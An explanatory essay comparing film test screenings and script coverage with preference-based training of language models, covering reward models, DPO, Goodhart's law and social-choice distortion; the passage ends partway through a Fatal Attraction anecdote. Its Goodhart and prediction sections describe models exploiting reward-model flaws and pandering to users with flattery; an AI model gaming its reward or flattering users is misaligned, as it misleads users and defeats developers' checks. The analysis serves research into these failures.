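# Optimizing films for measured audience reaction, and what it suggests about training language models on human preferences

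## How films are tested and how language models are trained on preferences

Film studios collect reactions to a film long before its release. Paid readers grade the script, writers revise it using published story templates, and recruited audiences answer questionnaires about an unfinished cut. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something partly similar. They ask people to compare two answers to the same request, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose.

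Film studios and language model developers both have aims that are hard to measure. A studio wants a good film that earns its money back, and a developer wants a model that gives accurate and useful answers. Both instead measure a proxy score, which is a reaction that stands in for the aim, such as a preview card or a rater's choice. Optimization pressure is how hard they push to raise that score, whether by choosing among many candidates or by repeatedly changing one.

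### Where reaction enters a studio film

A studio film starts as a script or a book to adapt. If executives like it, it goes into development, where writers revise it. A green light releases the money for production. The crew shoots, the director and editor assemble a cut, and the studio may recut or reshoot parts of it before the marketing campaign and the release. Reaction influences the film at three points, through coverage of the script, the beat sheet writers use to draft or repair it, and the test screening of a cut.

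The major film studios hire readers to assess screenplays because there are so many of them. *From Storyline to Box Office*, by Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, cites an estimate from the mid-2000s that writers registered more than 15,000 screenplays a year with the Writers Guild of America, while American producers made about 700 films. Each script typically went to three or four readers, who each wrote a synopsis, recommended for or against production and noted any changes the script needed. This report is called coverage, and its verdict is usually "pass", "consider" or "recommend". People still did this work in late 2024, when Sneider interviewed several studio readers, known as story analysts, in *What's The Story?*. Helen Truong, an analyst at Sony, called analysts "the first audience to see a script". An analyst typically covers one script a day.

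On a coverage template from Duke Alumni (2019), the reader grades eight elements from poor to excellent, including dialogue, structure and commercial prospects, and gives an overall rating from 1 to 10. The reader also rates the writer and the project separately, each on a five-step scale from pass to recommend, and so can turn down a script but still recommend its writer. Readers help to change scripts as well as choose among them. According to the Editors Guild, the union that represents studio story analysts, analysts write detailed story notes besides coverage, and executives take these notes into meetings with writers and directors.

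A beat sheet is a template that lists the events a script should contain and the page on which each should fall. The best known, from the screenwriter Blake Snyder's book *Save the Cat!*, has fifteen beats. *In which Stuart reads the Save the Cat! books* (2012) gives their positions in a 110-page script, including the catalyst on page 12, the midpoint on page 55 and the hero's lowest moment on page 75. A script page takes about a minute on screen, according to Nelson University's *The Beat Sheet* (2015), so the page numbers also show roughly when each event should happen in the film.

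A beat sheet is a story template based on one author's view of what has satisfied audiences before. The writer applies it in advance, without any audience ratings. A script reader can also apply a template. The Duke form has spaces for a catalyst at pages 10 to 15 and a "big event" at pages 20 to 30, so a reader who follows it checks the script against a story template while grading it.

In a test screening, a recruited audience watches an unfinished film and then fills in questionnaires. Kevin Goetz, whose company Screen Engine/ASI tests films for the studios, described the steps in an interview with Maytum (*Taste Test*, 2022). The studio and the company first agree on the audience they want, say 60 percent women, with set splits by age and race. Recruiters then filter candidates by taste, for example by requiring that they have seen and enjoyed three films from a list of twelve. About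 1,400 people have to accept for 300 to turn up. The audience of 300 to 400 watches the film and answers questions about favorite scenes, confusing passages, the ending and whether they would recommend the film. About twenty stay behind for a focus group. The company then writes a report, and the filmmakers go back to the editing room.

Because of the taste filter, the score estimates how people already inclined towards this kind of film will react. It is a poor guide to how the general public will react, which it wasn't designed to measure.

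The headline number has more than one definition. Maytum defines it as the share of viewers who would definitely or probably recommend the film to a friend, whereas HowStuffWorks' *How Audience Testing Works* counts only "definitely". Another common figure is the top-two-box score, which SIS International's *Movie Test Screening Market Research* defines as the share who rate the film "excellent" or "very good". Because this score counts both ratings alike, it can hide a real change. Kevin Goetz 360's *Tales from Hollywoodland* describes a film whose ending drew the same complaint at four screenings. After a reshoot, many viewers moved from "very good" to "excellent", a shift that would not by itself have changed the top-two-box score.

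Audience research now also begins before filming. Screen Engine sells tests of a film's idea before the green light and live readings of the script in front of an audience before shooting starts. The press still covers test-screening scores. In July 2026, *How Rough Were Supergirl Test Screenings?* (Swann, 2026) relayed a report that the superhero film *Supergirl* never scored above mediocre.

### How preference-based training works

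Preference-based training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a language model towards outputs that people, or models imitating them, prefer. It comes late in a model's development.

The developer first pretrains the model on a very large body of text. The model learns to predict what comes next, which gives it broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject, and pretraining alone doesn't teach the model that distinction.

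The developer next fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers to the kinds of requests it will receive, such as questions in a conversation. The result usually serves as the reference model, the version from before preference training that later versions should stay fairly close to.

The model then produces two answers to one prompt, and a human rater chooses the better one. The main reason for this method, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly discard this information and train only on which answer the rater preferred. The chosen answer may still be wrong, because it only has to be better than the other one.

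Most of these raters are professionals who follow detailed instructions, though developers also collect choices and thumbs-up marks from ordinary chatbot users. The professional work is expensive; Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers also need new comparisons as the model changes, because comparisons are most useful when they concern outputs from the current model or a closely related one. Meta collected them in 14 stages for Llama 2.

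#### The reward model

Raters cannot judge every output that training will generate, so the developer trains a reward model: a model that learns from human comparisons to predict which output people will prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

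The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The logistic function σ turns that gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 percent, a gap of one gives about 73 percent and a gap of three about 95 percent. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers.

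Training adjusts the reward model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer two points higher. The larger penalty produces a larger correction.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, report that reward models typically agree with at most 60 to 75 percent of human choices they did not see in training, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Disagreement among raters may explain some of the shortfall, and a perfect score is probably out of reach.

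#### Optimizing against it

With a reward model in hand, the developer can score as many outputs as the computing budget allows without asking another person. The model under training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the first model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Formally, the developer looks for the model p that maximizes

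(average of r(y) over outputs y from p) − β × D(p, p_ref)

Here p_ref is the reference model, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model puts more probability on outputs that the reference model rarely produced. The objective is expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β penalizes drift from the reference model more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and without the penalty the new model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

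This objective has an exact solution:

p_best(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The distribution p_best gives each possible output the reference model's probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by Z, the sum of all those products, so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals β log Z − β × D(p, p_best). The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence D is never negative, so the objective is highest when D is zero, which means p = p_best.

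To see what β does, suppose only two answers are possible, the reference model gives the second one 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores it one point higher than the first. With β at 1, the second answer's share rises to about 40 percent. At 0.5 it reaches 65 percent, and at 0.1 it is 99.98 percent. The raters' preferences and the reward model are the same in all three cases, and only the optimization pressure differs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) has the same formulas and calls β a temperature, which fits because lowering it makes the probabilities concentrate on the top-scoring answer.

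Developers cannot compute the solution directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. They use reinforcement learning to approach the solution in many small steps.

#### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found that the same algebra makes the separate reward model unnecessary. They solved the last formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(p(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. This leaves a formula for the raters' choices in terms of the model itself and the reference model. The developer can therefore train directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest adjustments on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.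 Training requires no scoring loop and no newly generated text. In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, this method, called direct preference optimization, did as well as the older method or better. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used methods of its kind. It still relies on a proxy score, which now comes from the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities.

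### What developers reward in 2026

Language models are now trained with other kinds of reward as well as human comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three kinds in current use: human feedback, rewards for answers that a program can check, and rewards from rubrics. Rewards for checkable answers suit mathematics and computer code, where software can compare an answer with a known solution. They depend on whether the answer is right, so developers must still decide what else to reward, such as style, consistency or length.

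Developers use rubrics for tasks that have no single right answer. A rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model scores the output on each, and the developer combines the scores into one number. *RUBAS* (2026) presents rubrics as a structured alternative to both preferences and right-or-wrong checks. A rubric resembles the coverage form more than the preview card, with a grade for each element and an overall rating.

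People may be only indirectly involved in producing such a score. *C2* (2026) notes that human annotators write some rubrics and commercial language models write others. The judge may also be trained on other models' output. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models grade each answer against the rubric, and the researchers take the median mark for each criterion and train a smaller judge to reproduce those marks. AI raters are also used in ordinary preference training. Lambert writes that many teams new to the field skip human comparisons because of the cost and use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead. The mix of human and AI preferences used to train the latest commercial models is not public.

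Developers also use pairwise choices to grade finished models, including on fiction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, compares its model's writing with a competitor's, genre by genre. Across roughly 830 pairs of stories, DeepSeek's model won 81 percent of the choices on writing quality and 61 percent on following instructions. On song lyrics, it lost on following instructions, 22 to 8, but won on quality, 16 to 14. As with the two definitions of a film's score, the result depends heavily on which question the rater answers.

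### Matching the parts

The two practices differ most in whether people consider each score before making a change. Goetz told Maytum that he had tested more than 7,000 films in over 20,000 screenings, or about three per film. After each screening, people read the report, argue about it and decide what to alter. In reinforcement learning, the developer's staff choose the raters' instructions, the reward model and β, and they evaluate the model as training proceeds, but each score goes straight into the next update without anyone considering it first.

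| Part | Script coverage | Test screening | Preference-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | A paid reader, often several per script | 300 to 400 recruited viewers | Paid raters, users or AI judges, usually with a reward model standing in for them |
| Score | Grades and a verdict from pass to recommend | Share who would recommend the film; top-two-box score | One number per output, meaningful only relative to others |
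| Thing adjusted | The choice of scripts, and the script itself through notes | One film's cut, ending, music or title | The model's parameters, and so all its later outputs |
| Who interprets the score | Executives, producers and writers | Director, producers and studio, with the testing company's advice | The training algorithm at each update; staff between runs |
| Number of adjustments | One per rewrite | A few; about three screenings per film on Goetz's totals | One after every batch of scored outputs, many times in a run |

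## What choosing by a score should do, and what the comparison assumes

Studios and developers try to raise a score because they expect this to bring them closer to their actual goal. Whether it does depends on what else affects the score and how strongly they optimize for it. Statisticians and voting theorists have worked out much of this in general terms, so we can use their results to know what to expect from films and models before examining either.

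### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, warned that a pattern in the data usually breaks down when policymakers start using it as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant had introduced them in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a 2017 post that uses height as a proxy for basketball skill.

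In the regressional variant, the score is merit plus noise, so choosing high scorers selects for luck as well as merit. Tall people play basketball better on average, but a random seven-footer would probably not play as well as the best player, who was 6 feet 3. Likewise, a film that tests extremely well is probably good, but its audience was probably also generous that night.

The extremal variant appears when a score moves outside the range in which it used to track the aim. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 feet 11 because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. In Garrabrant's mathematical version, two qualities are correlated, and there is a limit on how much of both a candidate can have. At first, searching more candidates finds ones with more of both qualities. With enough searching, the winner has as much of the scored quality as the limit allows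 and only an average amount of the other. A comedy runs about a hundred minutes, so more jokes may improve both the film and its score until they crowd out the story.

In the causal variant, someone changes a feature that accompanies merit without producing it, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. A writer who follows a beat sheet can make the same mistake. If good scripts have an early catalyst because skilled writers wrote them, moving the catalyst to page 12 of a weak script will not make up for its writer's lack of skill.

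The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goal, such as an aspiring player who lies about his height. A director who wants to protect a cut has a reason to fill the test screening with fans. A language model could also learn to exploit its raters, though the models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to do so.

Garrabrant notes that the causal variant does not arise when someone only chooses among existing candidates, so a studio avoids it if it buys the scripts with the best coverage, but not if it orders rewrites to raise the grade. A developer doesn't avoid it either, because preference training changes the model.

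### Choosing the best of many

To calculate how much selection by a noisy score can achieve, suppose the merit of scripts follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reader's score for each script is its merit plus an independent error with the same distribution. The studio buys the script with the highest score.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the average distance between the highest and lowest of 10 standard normal draws as 3.078, and of 100 draws as 5.015. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the highest draw is on average half that distance above zero, at 1.54 or 2.51. Merit and error each have a variance of 1, and these add, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best score therefore averages about 2.2 among 10 scripts (1.54 × 1.41) and 3.5 among 100 (2.51 × 1.41).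 Because the variances are equal, on average half of the winning score is merit, which is about 1.1 among 10 scripts and 1.8 among 100.

Reading ten times as many scripts leads to a better choice. But the chosen script's score rises by 1.4 points and its merit by only 0.7, so the score's overstatement of merit grows from 1.1 points to 1.8. A second reading by a new reader would reveal the gap, because the new error is independent of the old one. The script that first scored 3.5 would score 1.8 on average. Garrabrant recommends still picking the top scorer in this situation, then using a second, independent measurement to find out how good it is.

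Better measurement also helps. If the studio averages the grades of four readers whose errors are independent, the top-graded script of 100 has an average merit of 2.2 instead of 1.8. Averaging does not remove an error that all four readers share, such as one that comes from learning the same story template. A reward model has a similar weakness, since any bias it learned from its raters affects every grade it gives.

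Nothing in this calculation makes merit fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Among the very top scorers, the correlation between score and merit approaches zero, so the score barely helps to rank them, but their average merit keeps rising as the cutoff rises. They show that this holds even when merit and error are correlated, provided both are normal and merit varies more than error does. If heavy selection makes a film or a model worse, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out.

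### When the error has a heavy tail

One possible cause is a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Formally, the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. An enormous score is then most likely due to a single enormous error, and the candidate's merit may be no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than merit's, the average merit of candidates above the bar falls back to the average for all candidates as the bar rises.

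This would happen in the script example if one script in a thousand received a freak bonus to its score, so large and variable that the script with the biggest bonus won regardless of merit.

| Scripts read | Winning score, ordinary errors | Winner's merit, ordinary errors | Winner's merit, with rare bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
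| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 100 scripts, the bonus rarely matters. With 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one script has it, and with 10,000 it is almost certain. A studio that looked only at the winning score would see it rise as the number of scripts grew. In model training, the equivalent of a script with the bonus is a text that the reward model happens to score absurdly high.

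The penalty for drifting from the reference model may not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that under heavy-tailed error, a model can answer almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an abnormal output. If that output earns a reward of a million, producing it once in 100,000 answers adds ten points to the average reward and barely changes the divergence from the reference model. When errors are instead light-tailed and independent of merit, loosening the penalty keeps raising merit.

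Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the distribution of rewards looked mostly normal. A deliberate search for texts with extremely high rewards found only modest ones. This is good evidence against heavy tails in those two models. It does not show that errors are independent of merit, which Kwa and colleagues doubted, and other reward models could behave differently. Preview cards have some protection against extreme scores because their scale stops at "excellent".

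In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) offer a rough rule for how much selection is safe when errors have heavy tails. The fraction of candidates kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and merit. A correlation of 0.9 permits keeping only the top half, and keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the script example the correlation is 0.71, so the rule would rule out selecting at all. The rule is far too strict for bell-curve errors, for which they find that the correlation among top scorers fades extremely slowly as selection tightens.

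The chosen candidates' merit can also end up below average if the worst candidates have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which merit falls to its minimum as the score rises. Pandering could produce this pattern. If false flattery is the surest way to please users, the highest-scoring answers will include some of the worst.

### Pooling different tastes

A score can mislead even when every rater reports their taste accurately. Suppose a studio asks viewers to rate each of two endings of a film out of 10.

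| Share of viewers | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 7 | 6 |
| 40 percent | 2 | 9 |
| Average rating | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Ending A wins the vote 60 to 40, although B's average rating is 2.2 points higher. The majority only slightly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B, but a vote doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A top-two-box score can fail in the same way. If a 7 or more counts as "very good", A scores 60 percent and B scores 40. The studio can still calculate the averages from its cards, but a developer who recorded only which answer each rater chose has no ratings to average.

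Training can also magnify the majority's advantage. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 to 40 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.4. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and β is 0.1, training on that gap makes the model give the majority's answer 98 percent of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that an error that looks minor in the reward model can become large once a developer optimizes against it.

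Reward models approximate a rule from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the training formula to a "hidden ballot box". According to Halpern and colleagues, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

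The Borda rule favors answers that few people object to. If 45 percent of raters rank three answers in the order X, Z, Y, another 45 percent rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 10 percent like Z best, then Z beats X and Y by 55 to 45 each, even though 90 percent of raters have another favorite. Halpern and colleagues note the standard criticism that the rule can favor bland answers over distinctive ones. They also describe how adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, a particular problem with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

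#### How large the loss can be

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by dividing the highest average satisfaction any model could deliver by the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users. For the two endings, choosing A gives a ratio of 7.2 / 5.0, or 1.44.

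Each of their raters follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula, so a rater who barely prefers one answer often picks the other, while a rater with a strong preference rarely does. The raters' choices therefore carry information about how strong their preferences are. If the formula uses the ratings of the two endings unchanged, the majority chooses A only 73 percent of the time, the minority chooses B 99.9 percent of the time, and B wins 56 to 44. If the formula multiplies each rating gap by five, which makes viewers more decisive, A wins again with almost 60 percent.

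Distortion therefore grows with decisiveness. If satisfaction is on a scale from 0 to 1 and k is the number that multiplies each gap in the formula, the two cases just described have k = 10 and k = 50. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2 for large k. At k = 10, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average satisfaction. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that trains a model to be chosen at least half the time against any other model, reaches this limit. Standard preference training has a worst-case distortion of at least about k, and this can grow exponentially with k when the model must also stay close to a reference model.

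Later work made the exponential result less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces it to a mismatch between the answers raters compared and the answers the reference model tends to write. If the compared answers come from the reference model itself, standard training with a cap on rewards does about as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. With a mismatch, the loss grows roughly in proportion to k times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that diverse preferences do not usually break preference training by themselves. A developer can therefore avoid much of the loss by choosing carefully which answers to compare. Some loss remains because single choices still reveal little about how strongly decisive raters feel.

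### The argument from film to models

The case for learning about language models from films has four steps:

1. Studios and developers cannot measure their aims directly, so both judge their work by a proxy score.
2. In both fields, raters' reactions depart from the aim in regular ways, for example by favoring what is pleasant at the moment of rating.
3. Pushing harder on such a score increases these departures along with merit.
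4. Damage that scores have done to films should therefore also appear in preference-trained models, unless some difference between the two prevents it.

Film testing and language model training both rely on proxy scores, but in mathematics the reward for a checkable answer is close to the actual aim of training. The comparison with film therefore applies to the qualities that people or AI judges rate, such as tone, helpfulness and style.

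The two fields differ most in how far raters' reactions depart from the aim. A commercial film exists largely to please its audience, and a viewer who enjoys it may recommend it to friends, which is what the studio wants. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, however, may be delighted with a wrong answer. This difference should make pandering worse in models than in films. The difference is smaller when a model writes a story for entertainment, or when a film is meant to disturb its audience or to last for decades.

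Whether stronger optimization does damage depends on the score's errors, and the number of revisions determines how strong the optimization is. If the three or so cuts a studio tests were independent candidates like those in the script example, the best one's score would overstate its merit by 0.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the best of a thousand. Real cuts of one film resemble each other, so the studio has even less room to select. A model goes through a very large number of updates, so the film record should understate how far a model's score can exceed its merit. Templates are an exception, because writers and studios can refine them over thousands of films, and the pressure on films may also be large at that scale.

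People interpret film scores before acting on them. An editor who learns that viewers disliked a scene can ask whether they were confused or were meant to be uncomfortable. Lambert and Calandra write that developers commonly assume a language model is improving as long as its reward is rising. Lambert and Calandra instead treat the reward model, the training and the final evaluation as separate, so someone has to check that they agree. Nobody interprets each score during training, which should make it easier for a model to exploit the score's flaws. But people can also misjudge a score. A frightened executive may cut a good scene because of one bad screening, whereas a developer can keep the earlier version of a model and run the test again.

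The last difference is that a film is the same for everyone, while a model answers each user separately. This has mixed effects. In the example of the two endings, showing A to the majority and B to the minority would raise the average rating from the 7.2 that B gets alone to 7.8. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method that does this for groups a developer can recognize, for instance from account settings. The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mix. Personal answers should reduce the neglect of minority tastes, but they should also make flattery easier, because a model can agree with each user's opinions and a film cannot do that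 for everyone in the cinema. A model that is not personalized carries a different risk, because its habits appear in everything it writes, whereas films come from thousands of people with different habits.

Developers can run experiments on models directly, and those experiments are better evidence about models than films are. Films are still useful because critics and audiences have had decades to revise their opinions of films that tested badly, while most model experiments end within weeks or months.

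### Five predictions

1. Scores outrun merit. This needs only an imperfect score and some selection, so it should hold in both fields, with a larger gap in models because they go through more adjustments. Whether merit also falls is a separate question that depends on the errors.

2. Outputs grow alike. Averaging over tastes favors answers that few people object to, and shared templates push scripts in the same direction. Among films, the change should be slow and spread over many studios. In a model it should appear soon after preference training, as less variety than the reference model had. If trained models write as variedly as their reference models, the prediction is wrong.

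3. Content panders. Raters reward what they enjoy at the time, so test screenings should favor endings that leave viewers happy, and preference training should favor answers that agree with the user. The effect should be stronger in models, whose aim lies further from the user's pleasure.

4. People and models game the measurement. In film, the likely culprits are writers and filmmakers who know how readers and test audiences grade. In training, the model itself can come to exploit flaws in the reward model, without anyone intending it. Raters may also exaggerate their preferences to steer the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies voting rules that remove this temptation. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly drawn rater, who then gains nothing by misreporting them.

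5. Work whose merit shows late, or only to a few people, is undervalued. A test audience fills in its cards minutes after the film ends, and a rater usually judges a model's advice before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (2025) describes a remedy in which the rater first sees a simulated outcome of the advice. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate reactions. Waiting does not help work that only a minority loves, like ending B, which loses the vote however long the studio waits. For such work the studio or developer has to record how strongly people feel, or give different audiences different versions.

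## Case histories of test screenings

A studio uses the questionnaire to measure how much an audience liked a film, and learns why mostly from the discussion afterwards. In the 2025 podcast episode *The Art of Audience Test Screening Focus Groups in the Filmmaking Process*, Goetz, Hayman and colleagues describe how Screen Engine runs this discussion. Before the film starts, staff approach about 30 people in their seats, looking for those who are talkative, articulate and typical of the audience the studio wants. After the film, about 20 of the 30 move to the first two rows, and the filmmakers and executives sit behind them.

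The moderator has 25 to 30 minutes and a guide with a dozen or more questions. Aaron Feuer, one of the company's moderators, opens by asking for a word or phrase that describes the film. Another moderator, Terri Cavanaugh, asks for a show of hands on the ending, because a hand that goes up slowly can reveal a doubt the viewer left off the survey. Goetz thinks the most useful question is why someone who chose "very good" didn't choose "excellent".

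Goetz avoids participants who have committed to one position. Ari Virgil-Paige, a third moderator, adds that very enthusiastic viewers are little help if they want nothing changed. The filmmakers therefore hear mainly from people with moderate opinions, which makes it harder to notice when a minority loves the film. A moderator can also influence the answers. In the same episode, Goetz raises the critics' objection that asking about pace makes viewers think about pace. Virgil-Paige replies that the filmmakers held the screening to ask such questions, which doesn't really answer the objection.

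Goetz's team delivers a 40-page report within 24 hours, according to the Rutgers Foundation. The report includes the scores, which researchers compare with results for earlier films (Marich, 2025, *Dialing In Fickle Film Audiences*). Studios also use rough thresholds. Frank Oz, who directed *Little Shop of Horrors* (1986), recalled that a film needed a "recommend" score of 55 percent for release. Goetz told Maytum that films of mixed genre often don't test very well, so a studio that judges a black comedy against ordinary comedies may think it worse than it is. Goetz also counts how many invitations it takes to fill one seat, and treats the number as an early sign of how hard it will be to sell tickets.

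### From sneak previews to research companies

Filmmakers watched how audiences reacted long before anyone counted their answers to questions. According to the Rutgers Foundation, Charlie Chaplin and Buster Keaton tried out comic sequences at local theaters after the scheduled feature, where they could hear whether people laughed.

The pollster George Gallup brought quantitative audience research to Hollywood. In the University of Notre Dame's *Film professor discovers Gallup polled movie audiences*, the historian Susan Ohmer describes his invitational preview, in which people from the target audience saw a film early and filled in questionnaires. Gallup also gave viewers a dial to rate each scene as they watched. Disney used Gallup previews for every film it made from 1946 to 1952, and some of its animators resented seeing their work reduced to "enjoyment rankings".

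Gallup's Audience Research Institute tested ideas as well as finished films. In May 1940 it reported to the studio RKO on three possible projects for Orson Welles, then 25 years old. With *Invasion from Mars* set at 100, *Heart of Darkness* scored 73 and *Smiler with a Knife* 60. Leaving Welles's name out of the descriptions made almost no difference to the ranking, according to the memo, which is reproduced in the online archive *Correspondence & Press*. RKO made none of the three with him. His first film was *Citizen Kane*, which RKO never previewed because he told it not to.

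The modern test-screening business dates from 1978, when Joseph Farrell and Catherine Paura founded National Research Group (NRG). In the early years they did their own interviews in parking lots and sometimes bribed children with ice cream, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joseph Farrell dies at 76; introduced market testing to Hollywood*. Francis Ford Coppola's *Apocalypse Now* was one of their test cases. By 2003 the studios were spending about $100 million a year on testing films and advertising campaigns, and NRG had held nearly all of that business for years.

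Online research then broke up this near-monopoly. The Los Angeles Times' *Audience tests* describes how new companies replaced telephone polls about coming releases and the shopping mall interviews that studios had used to test trailers and advertisements. Screenings stayed in cinemas because producers and directors wanted to hear the laughs and boos. But Screen Engine now also has an online screening platform, and Virgil-Paige often runs focus groups online.

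### Repairs of confusion, tone and pace

Some changes help a scene do what its makers already wanted it to do. The preview of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* on May 9, 1981, at the Northpoint Theatre in San Francisco, settled a choice of this kind. The crew had filmed two versions of a scene in which Indiana Jones meets a huge swordsman in a Cairo street. In one, they fight, whip against sword. In the other, an exhausted Jones shoots the man. George Lucas, the executive producer, reportedly preferred the fight, and Steven Spielberg, the director, preferred the shooting. They previewed the shooting, which was the shorter version, and it got the biggest laugh in the film. Lucas accepted the result, according to Lucasfilm's *History in Objects*, and the film opened five weeks later with the shooting in it.

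The preview didn't compare the two versions, because the audience never saw the fight. But the scene was meant to get a laugh, so the measured reaction was almost the same thing as the filmmakers' aim, which leaves little room for pandering. The filmmakers learned how the audience reacted by listening, since the questionnaire did not list the scene. On the one surviving card, a male viewer aged 16 to 20 numbered several other scenes from one ("opening of the ark") to seven ("flying wing fight") and found nothing to dislike.

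Comedy filmmakers still use screenings this way. The makers of *Bridesmaids* (2011) argued over many of its jokes, and kept a scene of food poisoning in a dress shop because test audiences loved it. Rebecca Keegan, a film writer, told On the Media that Judd Apatow, the film's producer, uses screenings to check whether people outside his circle laugh at what he and his writers find funny.

Viewers can also mistake what kind of film they are watching. An early cut of the romantic comedy *Moonstruck* (1987) opened with dramatic opera music. The filmmakers replaced it with Dean Martin's "That's Amore", which prepared viewers for a comedy without changing the story.

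Women in the first test audience for *Hope Floats* (1998) disliked the heroine, played by Sandra Bullock, because she seemed indifferent to her mother's death. The filmmakers added a scene in which she finds one of her mother's dresses, holds it to her face and sobs. Marich, drawing on a book by Goetz and his colleague Bob Levin, reports that the film then tested considerably better. The new scene pleased the audience by making the heroine more likable, but it also made clear a grief that viewers had missed, without changing what happens to her in the story.

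### Endings the audience wanted

In the first version of *Fatal Attraction* (1987), a married man, Dan, has an affair with Alex, who refuses to let it end. After a struggle with Dan, she leaves with a knife that carries his fingerprints and cuts her own throat with it while music from *Madama Butterfly* plays. The police arrest Dan for murder. His wife, Beth, finds a tape on which Alex had spoken of suicide, and expects it to clear him. According to Bustle, the film ends without showing whether it does.

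Adrian Lyne, the director, told Abele in *Girl Crazy* that he and his main collaborators were happy with this ending until he saw it with an audience and the film "seemed to go flat". Sherry Lansing, one of the producers, remembered about six screenings. According to her account in Cheat Sheet, viewers at every one burst into applause when Beth threatened to kill Alex if she came near the family again. Frank Mancuso, who ran Paramount, concluded that viewers wanted Beth to kill Alex, though Lansing thought he was crazy.

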